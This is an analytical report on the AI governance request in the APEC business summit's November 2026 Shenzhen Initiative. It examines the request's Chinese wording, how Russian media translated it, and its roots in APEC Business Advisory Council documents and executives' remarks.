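# The APEC business summit's November 2026 call for an AI governance system

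## APEC, its business summit and how a request reaches the leaders

On 18 November 2026, at the end of a two-day summit in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen, business leaders from around the Pacific published a list of requests and pledges called the Shenzhen Initiative. One request was for a framework to govern artificial intelligence (AI). They addressed it to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), the forum of governments whose leaders were meeting in Shenzhen that week.

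### A forum that makes no binding rules

APEC began in 1989 as an informal dialogue among the governments of Australia, Brunei, Canada, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and the United States. According to APEC's *Our members*, China, Hong Kong and Taiwan joined in 1991, Mexico and Papua New Guinea in 1993, Chile in 1994, and Peru, Russia and Vietnam in 1998. APEC has had 21 members since then. Together they have about three billion people and produced 61.6 percent of the world's real GDP in 2025, as Chen and Cui reported in *AI Cooperation Priorities Outlined for Asia-Pacific* (2026).

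APEC calls its members "economies" rather than "countries". It says this is because members deal with one another there on trade and economic questions. SCMP's *Explained*, a primer from the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, gives a diplomatic reason, which is that the word lets delegates from China, Hong Kong and Taiwan all attend the annual summit. Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei" and Hong Kong as "Hong Kong, China".

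Cooperation in APEC is voluntary, its decisions are non-binding, and members reach them by consensus. A text passes only if every member can accept it, so Papua New Guinea can hold one up as easily as the United States can. Because the text is non-binding, a government that agrees to it and then does nothing has not broken a treaty. APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose members take on treaty obligations. APEC also lacks the budget of a regulator. According to its *How we work*, members contribute a total of five million US dollars a year, which funds a secretariat in Singapore and a range of projects.

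APEC's best-known promise is the goal its leaders set at Bogor, Indonesia, in 1994 of free and open trade and investment by 2010 for industrialised members and by 2020 for developing ones. APEC's *Glossary* describes even these Bogor Goals as a voluntary commitment and "a pledge of best endeavour".

### The summit, the council, the officials and the leaders

The CEO Summit, where the Shenzhen Initiative was released, is a conference with no power to make rules. It first took place in the Philippines in 1996, alongside the leaders' meeting, and it lets executives meet political leaders, officials and economists. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade (CCPIT), China's trade promotion body, organised the 2026 summit. CCPIT's chairman, Ren Hongbin, also chaired the summit. He had formally taken over as host in Gyeongju, South Korea, the year before (CCPIT, 2025).

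More than 2,000 representatives from the 21 APEC economies and 13 others, including Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland, attended the summit, according to *APEC CEO Summit 2026 kicks off in Shenzhen* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. They came from 115 of the Fortune Global 500 companies, from business associations and from international organisations. American companies formed the largest group from outside China, at nearly 20 percent. The leaders of twelve APEC economies took part, according to *Деловой саммит АТЭС призвал создать безопасную систему управления ИИ* (2026) by the Russian news agency Prime. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), Xi called unilateralism and protectionism "rampant" and asked whether the region should "open doors or close doors".

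The APEC Business Advisory Council (ABAC) is a permanent body with an official role. APEC's leaders created it in November 1995. According to APEC, each leader appoints up to three business people, who meet four times a year, write an annual report and present it to the leaders in a closed-door dialogue. The chair comes from the economy hosting APEC. The 2026 chair was Li Fanrong, who also chairs the Chinese chemicals group Sinochem. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)*, calls ABAC the forum's "sole official advisory body" of business representatives.

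The Initiative is a separate text from ABAC's annual report to the leaders, though the two are easy to confuse. ABAC closed its last meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen on 16 November, and the CEO Summit opened there the next morning. The Initiative's opening lines, in Xinhua's *2026年亚太经合组织工商领导人峰会深圳倡议* (2026), present it as the product of both the summit's discussions and ABAC's work that year.

The Senior Officials' Meeting, rather than either business body, drafts what APEC adopts. Its members are government representatives who meet several times a year, oversee APEC's committees and prepare recommendations for ministers and leaders. The host economy names its chair, who in 2026 was Chen Xu of China. The Economic Leaders' Meeting, the yearly gathering of presidents, prime ministers and their equivalents, is APEC's highest level and held its 33rd session in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The leaders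 end each meeting with a declaration that sets APEC's priorities for the following year.

According to APEC's glossary, the leaders consider proposals from senior officials, ministers and ABAC at that meeting. The glossary does not include the CEO Summit among them. Prime reported that the Shenzhen Initiative would go to the leaders for consideration, but the procedure has no settled place for a conference document of this kind. The summit had never before issued its outcome as an initiative.

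### From advice to law

Business requests normally reach the leaders through ABAC. Its members hold a dialogue with the senior officials at the officials' first meeting of the year and attend later meetings of officials and ministers, so a proposal can enter a draft months before any leader reads it. By mid-2026 the officials were already working on AI. City News Service (2026) reported that they met for two days in Shanghai to draft a cooperation framework covering AI, energy security and supply chains.

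Ministers take up the drafts next. The ministers responsible for digital affairs and AI met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026 and adopted their own statement, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). Foreign and trade ministers meet right before the leaders do, endorse the officials' recommendations and forward them to the leaders. Once the leaders have agreed on a declaration, the work returns to four committees and their working groups, which share practices, carry out research and run training.

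None of this changes what a company may lawfully do unless a member government passes a law or issues a regulation at home, which it is free not to do.

The Shenzhen Initiative entered this process very late. Xinhua reported its release on the evening of 18 November, and the leaders adopted their own documents the next day, after officials had spent months on the drafts. The business leaders could support what was already in those drafts but could hardly have added anything new. If their request has an effect of its own, it is likely to show in APEC's work from 2027 onward. People inside ABAC seem to expect this pace. In 总台环球资讯广播's *共话APEC｜深入了解中国 工商界人士收获满满* (2026), a Chinese state radio report on the council's November meeting, a Malaysian participant hoped its recommendations would take effect gradually over the next few years.

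### How a request for a visa became a travel card

One business request that is on record from start to finish concerned a much simpler matter than AI. In the mid-1990s, executives wanted to cross Pacific borders without applying for a new visa each time, and the Pacific Business Forum, ABAC's forerunner, asked for an APEC business visa. In its first report, *APEC Means Business*, dated 24 October 1996, ABAC complained that APEC had yet to act and repeated the request. It wanted a visa valid for at least five years, good for repeated stays of up to 60 days, with special immigration lanes at major ports of entry (ABAC, 1996). It also wanted the leaders to endorse the visa's introduction by the end of the year.

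Governments were already working on a smaller measure than the visa, a travel card. Australia had announced a plan for the card in November 1995, according to *APEC Business Travel Card* (McMahon-Hogan, 2024), a history of the scheme from Australia's Department of Home Affairs. On 23 November 1996, APEC's ministers welcomed a decision by Australia, South Korea and the Philippines to try it out (*Joint Statement*, 1996). Two days later, APEC's leaders asked the ministers to examine ways of carrying out ABAC's recommendations and to "consider" its call on the movement of business people, but they did not endorse the visa (*Declaration from Vision to Action*, 1996).

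The trial began in April 1997, and APEC set up a working group on business travel, the Business Mobility Group, the same year. ABAC was only partly satisfied. Its *Recommendations to the APEC Economic Leaders* (1997) called the card an "interim step" towards visa-free travel, which existed on 155 of the 306 possible routes between the 18 members at the time, counting each direction separately. The council found no progress on residency visas, which were also part of the original request. APEC's Committee on Trade and Investment made the card permanent from 1 March 1999.

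After that each member still had to act at home. According to APEC's case study of the scheme, Peru approved its entry in 2000, but its authorities first had to write the regulation, including a definition of a businessperson, and the card came into use there only in 2003. A traveller applies once, to the home government, according to the same study. That government checks the application and sends the details to the other full members, and each decides for itself whether to admit the person. APEC's guideline for this step is two to three weeks, but the average is about three months and some applicants wait a year, because no member has any say over another's pace.

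Nineteen economies are now full members of the scheme. The United States and Canada, which are not full members, issue the card to their own citizens and let foreign cardholders use faster lanes, but still require any visa a visitor would otherwise need. By McMahon-Hogan's count, 460,560 people held an active card in August 2024.

It is harder to say how much credit business deserves for this. APEC's *Business Mobility Group* attributes the card to its partnership with ABAC, but Australia had its plan ready almost a year before ABAC's first report. A willing government with a workable scheme may have mattered more than ABAC's advice. It also helped that three volunteers could start while cautious members watched for a few years before joining. ABAC had backed this "flexible consensus" in 1996, but added that it expected nobody to use it "to justify inaction". Thirty years later, the Shenzhen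 Initiative still asks APEC to strengthen the card, a few paragraphs below its request on AI.

The card was also easy for governments to share because each kept the right to turn away any traveller. Common rules on AI would probably require governments to trust each other more.

### What an AI governance framework is

AI governance covers all the ways a society steers how people build and use AI. Laws are the most binding. A statute can forbid a use of AI or make a developer liable for harm, and courts and regulators can enforce it. Technical standards are less binding and more detailed. A standard might specify how to measure a system's error rate or which records a developer should keep, but a company can ignore it unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. The term also covers the institutions that test AI systems, the rules companies set for themselves and, least binding of all,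 informal exchanges of information between officials from different governments. A framework is an arrangement of these parts that is meant to work as a whole. Prime's report of the Shenzhen call uses "system" where the original has "framework", which makes the proposal sound more mechanical.

APEC itself takes one of the softer approaches in this range. In July 2026, participants in an APEC forum on AI encouraged members to share experience in their *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). In August, APEC's sub-committee on standards met in Dalian, China, to discuss harmonising standards and spreading good regulatory practice for the responsible use of AI, according to China Daily's *APEC eyes need for standards to cover AI* (2026). Eduardo Pedrosa, who heads the APEC Secretariat, recommends continuous, non-binding dialogue in *APEC Secretariat executive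 director* (2026), a short item from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. He describes AI governance as a balance between promoting innovation and finding the right level of regulation, and warns that too much regulation could stifle the region's technology companies.

APEC cannot pass a regional AI law, so an APEC framework for AI could instead consist of common principles, a shared vocabulary and perhaps some aligned testing methods.

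## What the Shenzhen Initiative says about AI

The business leaders call for an AI governance framework in one sentence of the Shenzhen Initiative. That sentence has 43 Chinese characters, while the whole document has a little over 2,000 and deals mostly with trade, transport, energy, food and health.

The full text of the initiative is in Chinese, in 新华网's *聚焦APEC丨2026年亚太经合组织工商领导人峰会深圳倡议* (2026), posted on Xinhua's website at 20:44 on 18 November. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology later put a copy on its own site. There seems to be no official English version, although the summit had simultaneous interpretation in eight languages, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Xinhua's English report, *APEC CEO Summit 2026 releases Shenzhen initiative* (2026), is a four-paragraph summary that does not mention AI governance. Anyone who does not read Chinese had to rely on other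 news agencies' accounts of the request for an AI governance system, which differ from the original in important ways.

### Fourteen requests and twelve pledges

The Shenzhen Initiative has four parts, on openness and inclusiveness, innovation-driven growth, connectivity, and mutually beneficial cooperation. Each part starts with a paragraph of general principle, followed by requests to APEC and then pledges by the business community. The text contains fourteen requests and twelve pledges. On trade, for example, the Initiative asks APEC to cut non-tariff barriers, especially those that affect food, and the business community pledges to help set priorities for paperless trade.

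The initiative was the first in the summit's 30 years, Xinhua noted. The Chinese word, *changyi*, implies less commitment than the English "initiative", which can suggest a programme with staff and a budget. Zhang Jianping, of a research academy under China's Commerce Ministry, told the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV that it combines a proposal with an appeal for common action. It is not compulsory, Zhang said, and large and small economies alike can agree on it through consultation and then act. The similarly named APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030) is a programme that APEC's leaders adopted separately in 2025.

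The Shenzhen Initiative mentions AI only in its section on innovation. The section's opening paragraph describes AI as a strategic technology that is reshaping every industry and raising productivity, and warns that technological change also brings risks and calls for prudence. Prime quoted a close translation of this passage in its own report. The Initiative does not identify the risks. It could mean fraud, lost jobs, or systems that escape human control, and each would call for different rules.

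### The request, word by word

In its sentence on governance, the Shenzhen Initiative calls on APEC to build "a responsible, safe and controllable, interoperable and innovation-encouraging" framework for governing AI, and to promote AI that develops openly and inclusively, for everyone's benefit and for good ends.

The verb *goujian*, "build", suggests that no such framework exists yet. But in July 2026, according to APEC, Pedrosa of the APEC Secretariat described the APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030) as "a practical framework" for sharing expertise and advancing responsible AI. The Shenzhen Initiative does not mention that programme, and its wording could be a call for something stronger or only for APEC to carry on. Because Chinese nouns have no plural ending, it could also mean either one framework or several that fit together.

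In this sentence, *fuzeren* ("responsible") describes the framework itself, though people more often apply the word to companies or AI. Its root, *zeren*, can mean legal liability as well as responsibility. But the adjective is closer to "conscientious", and a lawyer could not derive a rule from it on who pays when an AI system causes harm. It is also unclear who would answer to whom. A developer, for example, might owe an explanation to its customers, a regulator or the public.

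*Anquan kekong*, "safe and controllable", is a set phrase in Chinese technology policy. *Anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against attack. *Kekong* means "controllable" but doesn't specify by whom. An engineer might take it to mean that a system can be switched off, while a government might want to be sure that a foreign supplier cannot switch it off. Both readings are reasonable, and they lead to very different rules.

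The most important word in the sentence for trade is "interoperable". Rules are interoperable when they differ but each government accepts work done to satisfy another's, so that a company might test a product once and use the results in several economies. APEC reported that participants in its July forum on AI had already called for "interoperable governance approaches". Their plural fits the word better, because a framework needs at least one other framework to be interoperable with.

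The Initiative uses the same word twice more, in pledges on cross-border payments by QR code and on early-warning systems for disasters. Anyone can check the results of those pledges, for example by seeing whether a Thai visitor can pay by phone in a Shenzhen shop. Rules are harder to check. On medicine, the Initiative uses more exact terms, asking APEC for regulatory convergence, reliance and mutual recognition in health care. Convergence means that rules grow more alike. Under reliance, one regulator uses another's assessment when it makes its own decision, and under mutual recognition each accepts the other's approvals. The Initiative uses none of these terms for AI, perhaps because medicine regulators have cooperated for decades and most APEC members have no comparable body for AI.

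The remaining phrase is *jili chuangxin*, "encouraging innovation". *Jili* means to motivate or give an incentive, so a strict reading would require governments to offer something, such as a protected setting where companies can test new products under a regulator's supervision. The phrase could also be read more loosely, to mean only that governments should avoid imposing heavy burdens.

These qualities can conflict. For example, if a government had to approve every powerful AI system before release, it would gain control but delay releases by months. The Shenzhen Initiative lists the four qualities without ranking them, so a government that wants strict controls and one that wants hardly any regulation could both accept the sentence. This is useful for a request that needs the consent of 21 economies, but it also means that a government's consent would be little evidence of what it intends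 to do.

The second half of the sentence is even less precise. "Open" could refer to open markets or to models that anyone can download and modify. *Puhui*, which also appears in the Chinese term for inclusive finance, means that benefits reach everybody, and *xiangshan* means "towards the good". These words express a hope for the technology but set no obvious rule.

### The other AI requests and what business promised

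Both remaining AI requests are about spreading the technology. In one, the Shenzhen Initiative asks APEC to deepen cooperation on "AI Plus", the Chinese government's label for bringing AI into existing industries and services, and to support training and digital capacity in developing economies and smaller firms. It calls for AI to promote economic growth, improve "social governance" and raise people's well-being. Social governance is a Chinese term for how the authorities run society, from neighbourhood services to public order, so this request includes using AI to govern people. Some APEC members would probably be warier of that aim than of training for small firms.

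The other request, the most practical of the three, is for targeted pilots, capacity building and shared digital infrastructure to help micro, small and medium-sized enterprises use AI. It also includes efforts to spread applications that work across industries. A small manufacturer often cannot pay for specialists or computing power before it knows whether AI will help. A pilot would let it find out, and shared infrastructure would lower the cost of continuing. CCTV reported that many participants at the summit's AI panel on 17 November were concerned about how smaller companies could share in the gains.

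Businesses made three pledges in return. First, they would use AI responsibly and follow ethical principles for it: openness and transparency, protection of privacy and security, and ensuring AI is controllable and trustworthy. Second, they would apply AI to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, and develop energy-saving computing and data centres that run on renewable power. Third, they would promote AI in what the text calls high-value settings: clean energy, manufacturing, logistics, climate adaptation and green finance.

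The Initiative pairs its request for a governance framework with an ethics pledge, in which companies promise to use AI responsibly. The pledge does not cover how companies build AI, test it or decide when to release it, although the firms that develop the most powerful systems make their most important choices at those stages. A bank or a shipping line could keep the pledge in full while its AI supplier had promised nothing specific.

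None of the pledges has a figure or a date. The one on data centres could have had both, since a share of renewable power is easy to measure. The pledge to promote AI in profitable industries requires little new from companies, because many of them would do so anyway. Four of the six AI items in the Initiative are about using AI or supplying the computing for it, and two are about rules or conduct. The news coverage gave more emphasis to rules and conduct.

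### How the request changed in translation

Prime published its report about two hours after the Chinese text came out. According to its headline, the summit had called for a "safe" system for governing AI. The opening sentence lists responsibility, safety and controllability as the principles behind the system. Prime then quotes the request itself. The quotation includes innovation, which the opening sentence left out, but not interoperability. An ellipsis marks a cut earlier in the quoted sentence, but none marks the missing word "interoperable", so a Russian reader can't tell from the quotation that it is missing.

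Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, ran a summary almost identical to Prime's opening sentence, with the word "system" and the same three principles. Sputnik's English-language *APEC CEO Summit Calls for Renewed Commitment to Free Trade Environment* (2026) has the shortest version, a single sentence reporting a call for "an AI management system" with two principles, responsibility and security. It dates the Initiative's release to 19 November, one day after the actual date.

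| Version | What it asks for | Responsible | Safe or secure | Controllable | Interoperable | Encourages innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text | framework | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Prime, quotation | system | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Prime, opening sentence | system | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Vedomosti, summary | system | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sputnik | management system | yes | yes | no | no | no |

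These reports are hardly independent. Prime and Sputnik both belong to the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya, and Vedomosti's wording is too close to Prime's to be a coincidence. They may all reflect one translator's choices.

Part of the trouble is the Russian word *upravlenie*, which can mean governance, management or control. *Sistema upravleniya* is ordinary Russian for both the controls of a machine and the management of an organisation. Sputnik translated it as "AI management system", but specialists and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 use that English term for the procedures by which a single company oversees its own AI. Prime's translation of the second half of the sentence, about AI that benefits everyone and serves good ends, also loses some of the meaning by using *vygodny*, which means "beneficial" but leans towards "profitable".

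The Shenzhen Initiative puts safety and control first, but pairs them with "interoperable" and "encouraging innovation". The shortened versions omit these terms, so a reader would conclude that business had asked governments for a single regime to keep AI under control. That would be surprising, since companies seldom ask for more control over themselves. The full request is closer to what one would expect from a business conference. A company that sells an AI product in ten APEC economies may face ten sets of paperwork, and would like one set to be accepted everywhere. It would also like rules that don't slow it down.

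Sputnik's sentence is also misleading because it begins "The members called for". In an article about APEC, most readers would take "members" to mean the 21 governments, which had not made this request.

### Who speaks in the document

The Initiative is written throughout in the voice of "we", the business community of the Asia-Pacific. It carries no signatures or list of companies, and the CCPIT officials who explained its origins mentioned no vote. The clearest account comes from Shan Ming, deputy head of CCPIT's international cooperation department, in *30年首次！深圳前海发出的这份倡议，写了什么？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state radio channel 中国之声. Shan said the Initiative was drawn up in the name of the summit's chair and brings together documents from all four of ABAC's 2026 meetings. According to Shan, it therefore has broad consensus behind it and represents the common position of the region's businesses.

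A chair's text is quicker to produce than a negotiated one because participants don't have to approve it line by line, but it binds at most the chair. Sending an executive to Shenzhen did not commit a company to running its data centres on renewable power.

Much of the document had taken shape before the participants arrived. According to Xinhua, CCPIT spokesman Wang Wenshuai announced the Initiative on 30 October, 18 days before the summit opened, and gave its four themes in the same words as the final text. He said the text would draw on ABAC's agreed advice and on discussions at the summit, and would keep closely to the theme of China's host year. By then, ABAC had met in Jakarta, Mexico City and Bangkok and agreed on 14 documents.

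On 15 November, CCPIT's vice-chairman, Li Qingshuang, was still saying that the summit would form the Initiative out of its discussions (王 and 李, 2026, *2026年APEC工商领导人峰会各项筹备就绪*). The schedule left little time for that. All seven panel sessions took place on 17 November, and the text came out the following evening. A participant's suggestion could have been added as a phrase or an extra item, but a day was too short for a debate over the meaning of "controllable".

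Some of the wording of the AI request reflects this early drafting. *聚焦APEC｜2026年APEC工商领导人峰会将举行 这些亮点不容错过* (潘, 王 and 杨, 2026) reports that, two days before the summit, CCPIT gave the AI panel's title as "building an open and inclusive ecosystem for AI innovation". The organisers had therefore chosen the Chinese words for "open" (*kaifang*) and "inclusive" (*puhui*) before the panel took place, and both words appear in the second half of the request.

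Other passages also reflect China's influence as host. Xinhua's *APEC CEO Summit 2026 to help promote cooperation, prosperity* (2026) reported that China had named openness, innovation and cooperation as its priorities for APEC in 2026, and these words head three of the Initiative's four parts. The region's businesses also pledge in the Initiative to build partnerships through platforms such as the China International Supply Chain Expo, which CCPIT organises. A closing paragraph praises Shenzhen and the surrounding Greater Bay Area. Shan told 中国之声 that Chinese representatives had sat in every ABAC working group and made proposals on subjects including wider access to AI, and that the results had gone into the Initiative.

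ABAC's contribution to the Initiative is visible, so it would be wrong to treat the document as Chinese policy issued in the name of business. Hosts do commonly shape the texts of their own conferences. But Anna Curzon, who chairs ABAC's working group on regional economic integration, said that paperless trade came first in ABAC's statement, and the Initiative includes a pledge on it. AI and digital governance were also among the four subjects that came up most often at ABAC's 2026 meetings, according to Phoenix TV. ABAC's members come from all 21 economies, so a request based partly on its work has wider support than one CCPIT wrote alone.

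ABAC's members agreed to ABAC's documents, but the chair's staff decided what to take from them and how to phrase it. The sentence on AI governance is so dense that its meaning depends mostly on that phrasing. It is therefore accurate to say that APEC's business summit called for an AI governance system, but saying that Asia-Pacific companies agreed on one would claim too much.

### What the text leaves out

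The Initiative does not define AI, governance or any of the four qualities the framework should have. It does not assign the work to an APEC committee or a group of ministers, and it sets no date for a draft. It also has no thresholds to determine which AI systems the framework would cover. A legislature might base such thresholds on the computing power used to train a model, the number of its users, or sensitive uses such as hiring and medical diagnosis. Without them, the same framework could apply to a shop's chatbot and to the most capable models in the world. The Initiative also has no provisions for enforcement or for checking whether companies have kept their pledges.

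Some of these gaps are not the drafters' fault. APEC cannot enforce anything, so it could not have acted on a request for penalties. A computing threshold can go out of date within a year or two, and choosing one would have meant favouring some members' laws over others'. Even governments that agree with one another take a long time to settle definitions. The Initiative makes 26 requests and pledges, on subjects from air travel to healthy ageing, and has room for about a sentence on each. A chair who wants to satisfy 2,000 guests will also prefer wording that offends nobody. According to Zhang's description of an initiative, the detail comes later, when economies consult one another.

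The Shenzhen Initiative is a short statement, not a treaty, which explains why it has no definitions, thresholds or penalties for AI. This does not explain as well why it names no responsible body and sets no date, because it is more specific on other subjects. It asks APEC to update its Connectivity Blueprint, which covered 2015 to 2025, for the next ten years. It also names the APEC Business Travel Card, the forum's open-skies agenda, a centre for paperless trade and a dialogue on carbon markets. It does not mention the APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030) or the digital and AI ministers who met in Chengdu in July, though a reference to either would have taken about a dozen characters. ABAC's 1996 visa request was not a treaty either, but it included exact terms and a deadline.

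CCPIT's officials had set a higher standard. Li had promised a framework for joint action that people could put into practice and follow up, as 潘 and colleagues reported, and Shan used much the same words after the release. The part on the Connectivity Blueprint meets that standard, since in a year or two anyone will be able to see whether a new version exists. The part on AI governance includes no comparable result to check. APEC's members could answer the request with a page of shared principles or with a joint scheme for testing AI systems, and the text doesn't indicate which the business leaders had in mind.

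## What business leaders wanted from AI rules

CCPIT's officials said the Shenzhen Initiative drew on ABAC's work in 2026 and on the discussions at the summit. ABAC published letters, a report on AI and a summary of its advice to the leaders, while journalists covered the summit's speeches and interviewed some of the guests. These public sources support most of the request for an AI governance framework, but they support some of the request's words much more than others.

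### ABAC's report on AI at work

ABAC's report on AI came out on 17 November, the day the summit opened. APEC (2026) announced it under the headline "AI is Delivering Results Across APEC, ABAC Report Shows". The report began as a joint project on traditional sectors by ABAC's Canadian and Chinese members, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. In a July letter to APEC's digital and AI ministers, ABAC (2026) said it had examined fourteen cases of AI use in traditional industries and found measurable gains in productivity, efficiency, resilience and competitiveness.

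On 16 November, Jan De Silva, who chairs ABAC's working group on digital issues and innovation, described three cases of AI use to reporters (Beijing News, 2026, *APEC观察丨专家：成功应用人工智能应从业务问题出发*). In China, Xiaomi cut the time for a car inspection from 20 seconds to 2, with accuracy above 99.9 percent. In New Zealand, eShepherd, which sells virtual fencing for cattle, now handles warranty claims in five days instead of four weeks. In Indonesia, FisTx helped shrimp farmers raise their success rate by 20 percentage points.

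Fourteen cases can show that AI can help in a car plant or a shrimp pond, but not how often it does. All three of De Silva's examples were successes, and governments could also learn from companies that tried AI and gave up. Two of the figures are hard to judge without more detail. If one car in a thousand had a fault, a system that passed every car would be right 99.9 percent of the time without catching a single fault. The shrimp farmers' success rate could have gone from 30 to 50 percent or from 75 to 95. The cases also provide little evidence about regulation, since the companies got these results without any regional framework for AI.

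De Silva drew three lessons. Successful companies knew what they wanted to improve before they chose a technology. Results depended on having suitable data, involving staff and changing how people worked, so the most advanced system was not necessarily the most effective. Smaller firms did not need to build AI themselves, since it increasingly comes inside ordinary software. This last lesson also matters for rules, because a shop that gets AI inside its accounting software can't test the model, so a safety rule would have to apply to the supplier.

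ABAC recommended that governments focus on practical uses of AI, help companies adopt proven solutions, invest more in skills, improve trusted data infrastructure and create a regulatory environment that supports innovation. In 2027 it hopes to work with technology platforms and business associations to show smaller firms how to use AI in everyday tasks such as marketing and customer service. The recommendations and plans reported by Beijing News do not include a regional governance framework.

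### What ABAC asked governments to do

ABAC's advice on rules is mostly in other documents. In Bangkok in July, it finalised its 2026 report to the leaders. In *ABAC to Recommend Openness, Connectivity and Synergy to Strengthen Asia-Pacific Growth*, a summary of that report, ABAC (2026) said it would recommend "innovation-friendly governance frameworks" for the responsible development and use of AI and quantum technologies. It also wanted developing economies and small firms to have the digital infrastructure, skills and financing they need to take part. ABAC wrote "frameworks" in the plural, so if the Shenzhen Initiative's idea came from ABAC, it may not mean a single regional system.

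In an April report to APEC's trade ministers, ABAC (2026) complained that digital trade rules were a patchwork of approaches, "or no guardrails at all", on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, data flows across borders and data localisation (laws that require companies to keep data in the country where they collect it). ABAC asked the ministers for coherent rules on AI, trusted data flows across borders, and standards and regulations that work together. The complaint about missing guardrails suggests that ABAC wanted rules where none existed, as well as more consistency among existing ones.

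ABAC's July letter to the digital ministers was more specific. It asked for common data standards, updated data laws and datasets that reflect local conditions, industries and cultures. It also asked for "predictable regulatory pathways" for AI products and services and for greater mutual recognition between economies. In the Shenzhen Initiative, the business leaders used the term "mutual recognition" for medicine but not for AI. ABAC, their own advisory council, had asked for it for AI four months earlier, which makes it less likely that they thought AI was not ready for it.

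ABAC also proposed that governments add two new joint tasks to the Aotearoa Plan of Action, APEC's plan for reaching its 2040 goals, which is due for a five-year review. One task was to create favourable conditions for AI, and the other covered data governance, AI, cybersecurity and standards. The Initiative left both out of its request on AI governance, so the final text is less specific than ABAC's advice.

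Elsewhere the Initiative closely copies ABAC's letter, which asks for "targeted pilots, capacity building initiatives and shared digital infrastructure" to help small firms adopt AI. The Initiative lists the same three items in the same order. This is good evidence for CCPIT's account of the Initiative's origins, at least on access for small firms.

The sentence on governance has a more mixed origin:

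- **Responsible:** ABAC used this word for AI throughout 2026. In June, its New Zealand member Brett O'Riley said that work on digital trade should give priority to developing and using AI responsibly, according to CGTN (2026).
- **Interoperable:** ABAC asked for "coherent and interoperable digital trade rules, including for AI".
- **Encouraging innovation:** This is close to ABAC's "innovation-friendly".
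- **Safe:** ABAC had asked for "responsible, safe" AI a year earlier, in ABAC's *Report to APEC Economic Leaders* for 2025, but it did not repeat "safe" for AI in its 2026 letters or in the summary of its report.
- **Controllable:** ABAC did not use this word for AI in any of these texts.

ABAC's nearest match to the whole sentence is in a statement on quantum computing attached to the July letter, where it called for an "enabling, responsible, interoperable, non-discriminatory policy environment". ABAC discussed governance much more in that statement than in its advice on AI, including possible shared standards and regulation. It proposed only one regional framework in the letter's main advice on AI, to help economies judge whether they have enough computing capacity, data centres and energy.

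ABAC gave AI rules less prominence than trade and connectivity. At the press conference on 16 November, its chair, Li Fanrong, singled out the council's statements on a regional free trade area and on connectivity, according to Xinhua's *APEC Business Advisory Council 2026 meetings produce 14 outcome documents* (2026). Li also mentioned responsible AI, better governance frameworks and help for small firms as one item among several.

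### What executives said on stage

AI was the word a Xinhua presenter heard most often on the summit's first day, according to *财经慧说丨APEC工商峰会上，他们聊AI之“最”* (刘, 潘 and 张, 2026). Much of the talk was about why AI was not making more money. Robin Li, who runs the Chinese technology company Baidu, told the summit that spending on computing power, cloud services and AI usage had risen fast but many companies had yet to see much improvement in revenue or profit. He warned of a bubble if AI failed to produce practical value, according to China Daily's *Closer cooperation to unlock AI's potential* (2026).

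Joe Ucuzoglu, global chief executive of the consulting firm Deloitte, similarly said that chief executives were eager to use AI but frustrated by how rarely it produced worthwhile results, citing a new Deloitte study of AI in the Asia-Pacific. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported his remarks in *弥合“AI鸿沟”，APEC共筑开放创新与治理新底座* (高, 2026). He thought the main difficulty was fitting AI into large, complicated organisations, where a successful trial could still lead to nothing if nobody adapted it to the way the company worked.

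Surveys support the complaint. PwC, another large consulting firm, surveyed more than 4,400 chief executives, and 56 percent had not yet seen significant financial benefits from AI, 高 reported. Only 12 percent had seen both lower costs and higher revenue. In Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, a global survey of 3,500 senior leaders, 81 percent said AI had made decisions and execution faster, but only 25 percent were deeply transforming their business. These are executives' own judgements, and they can go out of date quickly as AI systems improve. Both firms also sell advice on adopting AI, so they benefit from finding that the technology works and that clients need help with it.

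If Ucuzoglu is right, common rules would do little to raise profits. ABAC listed "enabling regulation" among the conditions for successful adoption, along with trusted data, skills and access. But Ucuzoglu's explanation is about problems inside companies, such as badly run trials, which governments can't fix by recognising each other's tests. Weak returns may still affect the debate on rules, because a company that earns little from AI has more reason to oppose anything that makes it more expensive.

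Other speakers were concerned about who could afford AI. PwC's global chairman, Mohamed Kande, said a working AI ecosystem needs capital, infrastructure and skilled people, and that a few economies hold most of the capital. Kande wanted affordable access to computing power, models and the underlying technology, to prevent a new "AI divide". Saravoot Yoovidhya, chief executive of the Thai drinks company TCP Group, said digital transformation should not be a privilege of big companies. Yoovidhya proposed sharing technology and experience so that smaller firms pay less, and TCP has set up a platform linking China and Southeast Asia to do this. In the Chinese press, *在深圳，亚太工商界给AI合作画了一张“普惠”的图* (王, 2026) summed up the business discussions with the word *puhui*, "benefiting everyone", which is also in the Initiative.

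According to 高's report, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 54 percent of companies with annual revenue above one billion US dollars had scaled up AI across the whole business, compared with about a third of smaller companies. For AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, the shares were 40 and 22 percent. But "smaller" here includes companies with 900 million dollars in revenue, so the figures don't measure how family-run factories or shops are doing, and those are the businesses that the Initiative wants pilots and shared infrastructure to help.

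Michael Miebach, chief executive of the payments company Mastercard, said that companies need common standards if their systems are to work together as AI agents change commerce. He argued that uniform standards would also make cross-border payments safer and more trustworthy. On cybersecurity, he asked businesses and regulators to prevent harm by training people, sharing data, setting up early warnings and building security into products from the start. Mastercard clearly has an interest in common standards, since a payment network is worth more when more banks and shops can connect to it, but it probably also knows a good deal about fraud from handling payments in many countries.

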